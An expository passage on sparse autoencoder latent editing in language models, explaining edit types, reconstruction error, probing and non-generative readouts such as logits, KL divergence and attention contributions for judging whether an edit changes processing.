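# Editing sparse autoencoder latents to change how a model processes its input, measured without generated text

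## Sparse autoencoder latents and how they are edited

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks down the internal activations of a larger one, which are the numbers the larger network holds at some point in its computation. It expresses them as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many latents are active on texts with an obvious common subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers use latents to describe what a model represents. They also raise, lower or remove a latent while the model runs to see what changes.

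Researchers usually judge an edit by the text the model writes afterwards. But the edit alters a vector partway through the model's computation. Every later step uses the altered vector, and the computation ends in a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can record all of this without generating text, so they can measure whether an edit changes how the model processes its input separately from what the model goes on to write.

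### One forward pass

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

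A layer does not replace the vector at a position but adds to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ comes from the layer's attention step and mₗ from its feed-forward step. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step works on each position by itself. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

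A causal mask in such a model lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model cannot have different vectors at "bar" in the two sentences, because the words that distinguish the meanings come later. Only the final position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there.

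To make that prediction, the model normalises the final position's vector after the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With only two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

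Generating text takes many forward passes. After each one, a rule picks a token from the probabilities, the program appends it to the input, and the model runs again. Jørgensen and Hansen name the two simplest rules: take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling adds randomness to a comparison of edited and unedited runs. Even with greedy decoding, once the two runs pick different tokens, they no longer have the same input. A difference at the tenth word may then reflect both the edit and differences in the earlier words. In a single forward pass on the same input, the edit is the only difference between the runs.

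### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. The encoder gives each latent i an activation zᵢ, and the decoder builds an approximation ĥ of the original vector out of those activations:

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the latent's vector of encoder weights, bᵢ its bias, dᵢ its decoder direction and b₀ a constant vector. The function σ sets most of the activations to zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that wᵢ and dᵢ have different roles. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream to determine whether the latent is active, and the decoder direction is what an active latent writes into the stream. The two can point in different directions, which affects what an edit does.

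Training adjusts all these numbers so that ĥ comes close to h while few latents are active at once. Autoencoders differ in how they limit the number of active latents. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero, and its training loss penalizes the size of the remaining values. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any value below a threshold, which is learned separately for each latent.

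A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Sparsity is a criterion for choosing among them. Many researchers think that a network stores concepts as directions in its activation space, and that it stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that this overlap is useful only if few concepts are active at a time, since otherwise they interfere with one another. A decomposition with few active vectors is therefore a plausible way to recover the directions.

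That paper and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models in September and October 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, used a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether a similar method would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Public collections of trained autoencoders for open models followed, including Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, so outsiders could edit latents without training their own dictionaries.

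In each of the three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. This error can be sizeable, and it may contain information that the model uses but the dictionary does not capture.

Training gives each latent an index number but no label. To label a latent, researchers run the autoencoder over a large body of text, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and describe what the top passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. For latent 31164353 of their largest autoencoder, the strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones are on other bridges and monuments. A language model usually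 writes the descriptions because there are too many passages for people to read when an autoencoder has millions of latents. These labels describe when a latent is active, and they may not predict well what editing it will do.

### The edits

Every edit below amounts to choosing new activations z′ for some latents and moving the residual stream by the difference:

h′ = h + (z′₁ − z₁)d₁ + (z′₂ − z₂)d₂ + …

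Latents that the experimenter doesn't edit add nothing to the sum. The common edits to a single latent with activation z and decoder direction d are:

| Edit | What the experimenter chooses | Vector added to h |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | a coefficient c | c·d |
| Scaling | a factor α | (α − 1)z·d |
| Clamping | a target value v | (v − z)d |
| Zero-ablation | nothing, the new value is 0 | −z·d |
| Mean-ablation | a reference mean r | (r − z)d |
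| Patching | the latent's value s on another prompt | (s − z)d |

Scaling, clamping and addition can have the same effect at one token but different effects elsewhere in a text. Suppose a latent has activation 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Scaling by 3 adds 4d at the first token and nothing at the second. Clamping to 6 adds 4d and then 6d. Addition with c = 4 adds 4d at both tokens, whatever the activation, and does not need the encoder. Scaling and ablation are better for measuring what a latent contributes where it naturally occurs, because addition and clamping also force the latent into contexts where the model would not have used it. Templeton and colleagues also routinely clamp latents to negative values, although their encoder never outputs a negative activation. The latent then contributes a negative multiple of its decoder direction.

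Zero-ablation removes a latent's contribution. Zero is an unusual value for a latent that is nearly always on, so an experimenter may prefer mean-ablation, which fixes the latent at its average. This removes the variation between prompts but keeps the typical level. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines both ablations position by position and measures the activation with the decoder vector scaled to length one. This scaling matters because an autoencoder can halve every activation and double every decoder vector without changing its reconstructions.

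Patching needs two prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe a standard patching test, RAVEL, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. One prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the other asks which country Tokyo is in. The experimenter copies the values of selected latents from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, then checks whether the model now favours Japan while its answers about the language and continent of Paris stay the same. For a group of latents, the edit adds the decoded difference between the two sets of values and leaves the receiving prompt's other latents unchanged (*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, 2026).

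Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use a freer version of patching in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. For each pair of prompts, they choose some of the latents active on the first prompt to subtract and some of those active on the second to add. They compare the result with the effect of replacing the first prompt's entire activation by the second's. They also count how many latents the edit had to change, since an edit that swaps nearly all of them would succeed with any dictionary, even a random one.

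### Keeping the reconstruction error

Changing the latent, decoding, and passing the decoder's output to the next layer is a more obvious way to apply an edit, but it leaves out the reconstruction error. Even with no latent changed, the model would run on ĥ instead of h, and that substitution has its own effects.

Replacing a model's activation with its autoencoder reconstruction can severely damage performance, even when no latent is edited. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made this replacement at one layer of OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The autoencoder at layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot's success rate in simulation fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA expresses each action as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 steps on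 a scale, so small errors can shift a choice to the neighbouring step and then accumulate as the robot moves. A second robot model, π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, kept a success rate above 95% in the same test. The damage therefore depends on the model, and the variance explained does not predict it.

Templeton and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the activation into reconstruction and error, changing only the reconstruction, and adding the error back:

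h′ = ĥ(z′) + e = h + ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

If z′ equals z, the last two terms cancel and the model runs exactly as before. Since the decoder is linear, the formula reduces to the vectors in the table, which is why most edits add a vector to the original activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same reason for using a decoder vector directly, without passing the activation through the autoencoder.

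Hoang and colleagues instead run the model on the reconstruction, run it again on the reconstruction minus one latent, and compare the two runs. The error is missing from both, so it cannot account for the difference. Both methods subtract the same vector z·d, but the error-preserving edit subtracts it from h and theirs subtracts it from ĥ. Because the later layers are not linear, the effects can differ. The error-preserving edit is better for claims about the model as it normally runs, but if part of a concept is in the error term, ablating the latent leaves that part in place.

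### Layer, position and dose

A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of a particular layer, and editing its latents can affect only later layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the network. They then tested whether the method carried over to layer 17, which they picked arbitrarily.

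*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a latent's direction had to be added before the model refused 10 percentage points more requests in its generated answers. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of the latents tested at layer 20 never produced that increase within the range of strengths tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. The latents tested at the two layers were different, so depth may not explain the whole gap.

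Experimenters must also choose which token positions to edit. Templeton and colleagues edit every position. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position except the first and add directions only at the last. The causal mask prevents an edit at one position from affecting earlier positions. An edit at the final position directly affects the next-token logits, but an edit at an earlier position can affect them only if attention in a later layer carries the change forward, so editing an earlier position after the last attention step cannot change the next-token prediction.

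The size of an edit, its dose, needs to be judged relative to the length of the activation being edited. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports the average length of the residual-stream vector at the edited layers of three small open models as about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is less than 1% of the average length in the Qwen model and more than a quarter of it in the Llama model. Length also varies within a model. In the Qwen model it averaged about 840 on the answer tokens, roughly half its value on the prompt, so a constant coefficient was a much larger dose on the answer relative to the activation.

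The other common way to scale an edit is by the latent's own activation range. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) adds α times the latent's largest observed activation times its decoder direction, so α = 1 corresponds to that largest activation. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped latents to values between −10 and 10 on a similar scale, and usually had to go outside the natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related latents normally become active together, while the experimenter raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

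### One edit by hand

Take a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. At some token the activation is h = (3, 1), and the latent of interest has the decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Adding the direction with a coefficient of 5 gives

h′ = (3, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3 + 3, 1 + 4) = (6, 5)

The original activation has length √10, about 3.16, so the edit is roughly 1.6 times as long as the activation it modifies. Later layers receive (6, 5) instead of (3, 1), and any change in the logits or in the distance between the two output distributions results from that replacement.

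Feeding the edited activation (6, 5) back into the encoder may not return the expected value for the edited latent. Suppose this latent has encoder weights (0.5, 0.5) and bias −1. Its value on the original activation was 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and its expected value after the addition is 6, but the encoder returns 3 + 2.5 − 1 = 4.5. The edit can also activate other latents. Suppose a second latent has encoder weights (0, 1), bias −2 and a ReLU. It was off before the edit because its input was 1 − 2 = −1. After the edit its input is 5 − 2 = 3, so it switches on even though the edit did not target it.

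Re-encoding the edited activation does not return the intended latent values because the encoder and decoder are not inverses of each other. Adding c times the direction dⱼ shifts the encoder's pre-activation for latent i by c(wᵢ · dⱼ). The edited latent would return the intended value only if wⱼ · dⱼ were 1, but in the example it is 0.7. Other latents would stay unchanged only if their encoder vectors were orthogonal to dⱼ or they remained below their thresholds. In a dictionary with more latents than dimensions, the encoder vectors cannot all be orthogonal to every other latent's decoder direction. Khan and colleagues make the same point using only decoder directions. They note that an edit along one direction also moves the activation along neighbouring directions, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them.

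On unedited activations, these discrepancies largely offset one another. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives an identity for every active latent in which four terms sum to zero: the mismatch in the latent's response to its own direction, the cross-talk from other active latents, the bias, and the encoder's response to the reconstruction error. Editing one latent changes its contribution but leaves the bias and the reconstruction error unchanged, so the terms no longer sum to zero.

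The encoder is also only an approximation. Classical sparse coding, the older technique behind these dictionaries, finds the best sparse set of activations by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input. A sparse autoencoder computes its activations in one pass, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as trading precision for speed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that better sparse codes can exist than the one the encoder returns. A surprising value after re-encoding may therefore reflect the encoder's limits and reveal nothing about the model, because the model's later layers receive only the vector (6, 5), not the latents' values.

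## What the hypothesis claims and what would support it

Editing a latent guarantees that later layers receive a different vector, but we have to measure whether they process it differently and whether any difference is related to the latent's label. The hypothesis that editing a latent changes how a model processes its input therefore combines several claims, and an experiment can support one without testing the others.

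### Five claims

Suppose a latent has the label "plural subject" and the model reads "The man with the children". The verb has to agree with "man", so the unedited model prefers "is" to "are". An experimenter raises the latent, then looks at the output probabilities and at probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. The hypothesis makes five claims about the edit:

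| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit moves the activation as intended | Probes for the subject's number move towards "plural" at the edited layer | The probes stay put, or unrelated latents change as much as the target |
| Later layers respond | Later attention and feed-forward steps add different vectors, by more than after a random edit of the same size | Those steps add the same vectors as before |
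| The change fits the latent's label | What changes concerns number, and latents with other labels do not produce it | Latents with unrelated labels produce the same change |
| Other processing stays as it was | Probes for tense and sentence structure hold steady, as do predictions on unrelated texts | These move about as much as the target |
| The output probabilities shift accordingly | "are" gains on "is" | The two keep their relative probabilities |

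The second claim is easy to confirm by mistake, because an edit stays in the residual stream even if every later layer ignores it. If δ is the vector that the edit adds, the edited and unedited runs differ after the next layer by

h′ₗ − hₗ = δ + (a′ₗ − aₗ) + (m′ₗ − mₗ)

where aₗ and mₗ are again the contributions of the attention and feed-forward steps. A large difference ten layers later may be nothing but δ. Only the two brackets show that a layer has computed something different.

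An edit at the final position can also change the output directly. If the latent's decoder direction is close to the unembedding vector for "are", the edit raises that word's logit, and the probabilities shift as the label predicts even though the layers in between have not changed what they compute. To show a change in processing, an experimenter has to separate this direct effect from the edit's effect through the later layers.

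A large response to an edit can also have the wrong content. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), a philosophical account of when part of a language model represents something, discusses an edit meant to remove the subject's number from this same sentence. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the edit, and gives each 50% afterwards, that is evidence that it was using number. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% afterwards, its prediction may be worse, but it still separates singular from plural.

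Even when an edit shifts the output as expected, it may do so for the wrong reason. Harding imagines an edit that makes the singular and plural verbs equally likely, as the experimenter predicted, but also scrambles the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure. That scrambling may have caused the shift. The output can also stay the same when the edit works as intended. Most English verbs have the same past tense for singular and plural subjects, so an edit could change the model's representation of the subject's number throughout the later layers without changing the probability of "walked".

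### Information, use and control

A latent may carry information about a property, the model may use that information, and an operator may be able to control the model through the latent. These three conditions often occur together, but none follows from the others.

Harding sets three conditions for saying that a set of activations represents a property, and gives a test for each. The information condition requires a probe that predicts the property on inputs it was not trained on. Such a probe puts a lower bound on the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h:

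I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activation h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss is at least H(Z | h). If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

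The use condition requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding includes every plausible probe because nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, and an edit that makes one probe less certain may leave intact the version that the model uses. In practice, an experimenter can train only a sample of probes, so the evidence for use is a matter of degree.

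The third condition, misrepresentation, requires that the activation can be wrong about the input. Harding's invented example is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, an edit that moves the activation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

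Information alone does not explain errors of this kind. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of concepts of representation, gives the example of a person wearing prisms over the eyes, who at first reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, and the error appears only in how the person uses that information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition and a similar use condition, but rejects the third condition, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. For latent editing, the correcting edit is worth keeping either way, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse, but few will repair a particular mistake.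 The hypothesis also implies that researchers can produce misrepresentation on purpose, since raising the "plural subject" latent on a singular sentence should make the model process the sentence as though its subject were plural.

Control is separate from all three conditions. Ablating a latent tests whether the model uses it, while raising an inactive latent tests whether an operator can control the model through it. The results can differ when several latents encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing one may change nothing because the others compensate, but raising it far enough may override them all.

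### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that the information in a real model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, removed from the activations the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

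Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The results for four of the six properties, with the edit at the last layer, were:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
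| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions, so BERT was not using it to make them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The random baseline matters in the dependency row because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins its predictions. Only the gap between 7.1% and 12.3% can be attributed to the loss of dependency information.

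Removing part-of-speech information also caused the kind of errors one would expect from losing it. BERT predicted nouns or verbs at 3,982 of the 12,700 positions where determiners, conjunctions and punctuation belonged, up from 200 before the removal.

The finding that BERT did not use phrase boundaries holds for one layer and one task, in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When they removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

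The removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a non-linear version of the property may survive. Harding adds that the procedure does not protect other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones. Ablating a single latent is a far smaller edit and disturbs less, but it is more likely to leave copies of the information behind.

### Three test cases

The needle of a car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank, which the driver uses and the engine does not. Pushing the needle to "full" by hand therefore gives some control over when the driver stops for fuel, but none over how far the car can go. Whether the information is used, and what moving the needle controls, depend on what, if anything, responds to the needle. The push also destroys the information, because the needle's position no longer depends on the fuel level.

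After the edit, a probe at the edited layer outputs "plural" because the experimenter has just added the plural direction. This result confirms that the edit happened, which is the first of the five claims, but it doesn't support the other four.

Now take a latent that writes to a direction no later layer reads. The latent can still follow some property of the text perfectly, so it carries information, as the phrase boundaries in BERT did. A later step that computes r · h, for some weight vector r with r · d = 0, gets the same result however large the edit is:

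r · (h + c·d) = r · h + c(r · d) = r · h

The model does not use the latent, and editing it gives an operator no specific control. A large edit can still have an effect, because most current transformers rescale the vector to a standard length before each step. Suppose the vector h is (3, 1), the later step reads only the first coordinate, and the latent writes only to the second. Adding 5 to the second coordinate gives (3, 6). After rescaling to length one, the first coordinate falls from 0.95 to 0.45, so the later step receives less than half its usual input. This change has nothing to do with what the latent stands for, since adding any long vector at right angles to what the model reads would do the same.

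The third case is a latent that matters only for some later question. A story contains the words "Anna parked the red car and went inside to make", and an experimenter raises a latent for "blue" at the word "car". The next word is probably "coffee" or "dinner" with or without the edit. If the experimenter appends "some tea. The colour of the car was", the edit may determine whether the model predicts "red" or "blue". Because of the causal mask, the added words do not change the vector at "car", so the edit is the same in both tests. The experimenter writes the continuation, so the test does not require sampled text. The latent carries information throughout, but use and control show up only on inputs that call for the colour. Garden path sentences, whose opening words invite a wrong reading, allow the same kind of test.

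### What makes a latent a usable control

To give an operator usable control, an edit must reach a set target, not just shift the model in the right direction, and reversing its sign must move the model back. Larger edits should have larger effects, other outputs should stay nearly the same, and the edit should work on prompts that weren't used to design it.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, turns these criteria into measurements and adds a sixth, feedback, which is whether repeatedly adjusting the dose can bring the readout to several different targets. The experiments edit up to eight attention heads or layer components at a time, in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-4B. They do not use sparse autoencoders, but the protocol applies to any internal edit, and nearly all its readouts are logits or probabilities measured before any text is generated.

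For reaching a target, Zhang compares the requested change q in the readout with the achieved change F:

residual = ‖q − F‖ / ‖q‖

Suppose an edit is meant to raise the difference between two logits from −2 to 3 but raises it only to 2. The intended change q is 5, the actual change F is 4, and the residual is 0.2. Zhang counts a residual of 0.4 or less as success. To test reversal, the experimenter applies the opposite edit to a prompt that already shows the target behaviour. The test succeeds if the readout's final distance from its starting value is at least twice its distance from the value for the opposite behaviour.

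The results depended mostly on where the direction came from. Zhang tried directions computed from each test prompt and its own counterpart, and fixed directions averaged over training prompts. On multiple-choice questions in the humanities and in science and technology, and on the sentiment of the next word, two of the three methods for choosing sites reached the target in all eight runs with prompt-specific directions and in none with fixed directions. The results for reversal split the same way. A latent's decoder direction is also fixed, so the fixed directions are the closer comparison, and success with prompt-specific directions is little evidence about latents.

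Edits can meet one criterion and fail another. On refusal, which Zhang measured by comparing the probabilities of words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", all 48 dose curves rose steadily, yet no run reached its target or reversed. On the science questions, fixed directions gave strong dose responses that rose in four runs and fell in the other four. Half of these edits therefore worked backwards, which the strength of the correlation alone would not show.

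Zhang measured off-target change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The limit was an average of 0.001 on 32 unrelated prompts. The multiple-choice edits averaged between 0.11 and 0.58. Only one method ever met the limit, in four of eight refusal runs, and it also made the least progress towards its target. In a separate test, editing a single attention head had almost no effect on the unrelated prompts, but it did not make any additional target reachable. Low off-target change is therefore worth reporting only alongside the target effect at the same dose.

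Results were weakest when edits were reused on unseen prompts. For the humanities questions, one method recovered 99% of the desired change when Zhang kept the selected sites but refitted the edit's strengths on the new prompts. With the whole edit frozen, it recovered 2%. Randomly chosen sites also recovered 76% on average after refitting, although with a wide spread, which means that much of the 99% came from the refitting. Fixed edits for sentiment recovered about 94% of the desired change on average, but errors on individual prompts cancelled out in that average, and none of the eight runs met the residual criterion.

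Makelov and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on sparse autoencoders in 2024. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They tried to change either name, or the order of the names, in the model's activations. For comparison, they built a dictionary by hand, whose vectors were averages of the activations over all prompts with a given name or order. In over 80% of cases, swapping one of these vectors for another gave the same predicted word as replacing the whole activation.

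Latents did worse, even in autoencoders trained on this task, where editing up to six latents could change the order of the names but changed the recipient's name only to a small extent. In autoencoders trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced nearly all of the reconstruction. The web-text autoencoders did no better than a baseline of autoencoders trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values. The dictionaries were small and not thoroughly tuned, and the model was small, so the result does not carry over to the much larger dictionaries that followed.

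The study also found a property that the model used and the autoencoders mostly missed. One attention head relied on both names, and removing either changed the difference between their logits by about 0.5. But the autoencoders learned many clear latents for the recipient's name and few for the other name, whose contribution to the activation was slightly smaller. When no latent edit changes a property, the dictionary may lack a latent for it.

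### Baselines

An effect is evidence for a latent's label only if edits without that label don't produce it. Adding random directions of equal norm at the same layer and positions shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the edit, including the rescaling effect in the example above. Several random directions are needed because their effects vary. In Zhang's experiments on the humanities questions, random sites left an average residual of 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.95.

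Random directions are a lenient baseline, however. An autoencoder learns its decoder directions from real activations, so even a latent with an irrelevant label may affect the model more than a random vector does. Random latents from the same dictionary, at the same dose, are a stricter comparison. If raising a latent for cooking terms shifts the model's prediction from "is" towards "are" as much as raising the "plural subject" latent does, the "plural subject" label doesn't explain the effect.

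Someone who screens thousands of latents for their effect on twenty prompts will find a few that seem to work by chance. To guard against this, the experimenter has to fix the latent and the sign and strength of the edit before testing it on held-out prompts. These should include prompts where the property is irrelevant. Harding treats damage on such prompts as evidence that the edit has disturbed something else.

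### When no output changes

A sceptic can object that an edit hasn't changed the model's processing if it has no effect on any output. Every edit alters some internal numbers, and calling that a change in processing adds nothing if the model still behaves identically in all circumstances. Harding's use condition is similar, since it requires the output to get worse.

The objection is right about the set of all possible outputs, but an experiment measures very few of them. Each prompt gives one distribution over the vocabulary, and following the same passage with a different question gives another. As in the story about the red car, an edit can leave the first distribution unchanged but decisively change the second. BERT provides a real example, since removing phrase boundaries had no harmful effect when the word was visible but a small one when it was hidden.

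This reply could excuse any null result, because there is always another question to try. It is convincing only if the experimenter says in advance which questions the edit should affect and then asks them. If the edit has no more effect on those questions than editing random latents does, the claim about the output has failed for that latent and dose.

Later layers may respond to an edit, and layers after them may then cancel the response. Harding notes that back-up mechanisms may remove an edit's effect before it reaches the output, and suggests judging the edit layer by layer, by applying the unembedding matrix to each layer's activations and comparing the resulting predictions. Researchers have also measured edits that change a probe's reading but not the model's answer. Whether a canceled response counts as a change in processing depends on whether "processing" means the steps of the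 computation or only its result. Researchers who keep the five claims separate don't need to settle this question. They can report that the later layers responded and the output did not shift.

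## Measuring the effect of an edit without sampling text

Researchers can test all five claims by running the model on the same input with and without the edit and comparing the two runs. They call any quantity they compare a readout. Readouts can come from the middle of the network or from its output, and an edit can change one without changing another.

### Readouts inside the network

The simplest readout is the distance between the edited and unedited activations at a later layer, ‖h′ₗ − hₗ‖, which helps show whether later layers respond to the edit. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, perturbed the last token's activation at an early layer in steps of length 0.5 and measured the distance after the final layer. They preferred this distance to KL divergence because KL plots tended to obscure activation plateaus,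 the ranges of small perturbations to which later layers hardly respond.

Raw distances do not compare well across layers, because activations get longer with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore divides the distance by the length of the unedited activation:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Even a large relative distance may matter little. Each layer normalises its input, so a single coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). Cosine similarity ignores length, but it is highly sensitive to a few outlier coordinates (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021).

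The distance also includes the edit itself. To see whether later layers respond to it, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) projects the difference between the runs onto the added direction v:

projection = (h′ₗ − hₗ) · v / ‖v‖

If later layers did not respond to the edit, this number would stay constant. It decayed exponentially, so the layers must have written something that opposed the edit. The cosine similarity between the two runs also returned towards 1, but that is weaker evidence, since a constant edit becomes a smaller share of a growing activation anyway. Another check is to subtract the added vector at a later layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), this continued to remove the measured effect until late in the network, so the effect still depended on the original vector through most of the layers.

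Attention weights give a more specific view of how a later layer responds. An attention head computes its output at position i as a weighted sum of value vectors:

oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

The head computes each vⱼ from the activation at position j, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to one. If an edit changes the weights, it changes how much the head takes from each position. The change may also fit the latent's label. For example, in "The man with the children", raising the "plural subject" latent might move a head's attention from "man" to "children".

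A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the contribution of position j as

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

These contributions also add up to one, but they can be negative when a value vector opposes the output. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 30% to a token whose value vector has length 2 and points in the same direction. The tokens add 0.07 and 0.6 to the output, so the token with most of the attention supplies about a tenth of it.

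Real models have many such tokens, called attention sinks. In most of the vision-language models with sinks that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined, the sinks received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output vector's length. Gemma-4 was an exception, because the sinks in its sliding-window layers had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) uses small value vectors to explain why, in earlier work, changing BERT's large attention weights on separator tokens did not affect its predictions. Attention weights can also understate an edit's effect, because an edit can change the value vectors while every weight stays the same.

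Researchers can also pass a later layer's activation through an autoencoder trained on that layer and see which latents change. The labels of those latents help show whether the change fits the edited latent's label and whether the edit leaves unrelated processing unchanged. This method misses any change that ends up in the second autoencoder's reconstruction error, and its results depend on how that autoencoder selects its active latents.

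A linear probe scores a property as w · h + b, where h is the model's activation. Adding c·d to h, where d is the latent's decoder direction, changes the score at the edited layer by c(w · d), so probing there only confirms that the edit was made. Probing the same property at later layers gives evidence about whether the edit's effect matches the latent's label, and probing other properties tests whether they stayed the same.

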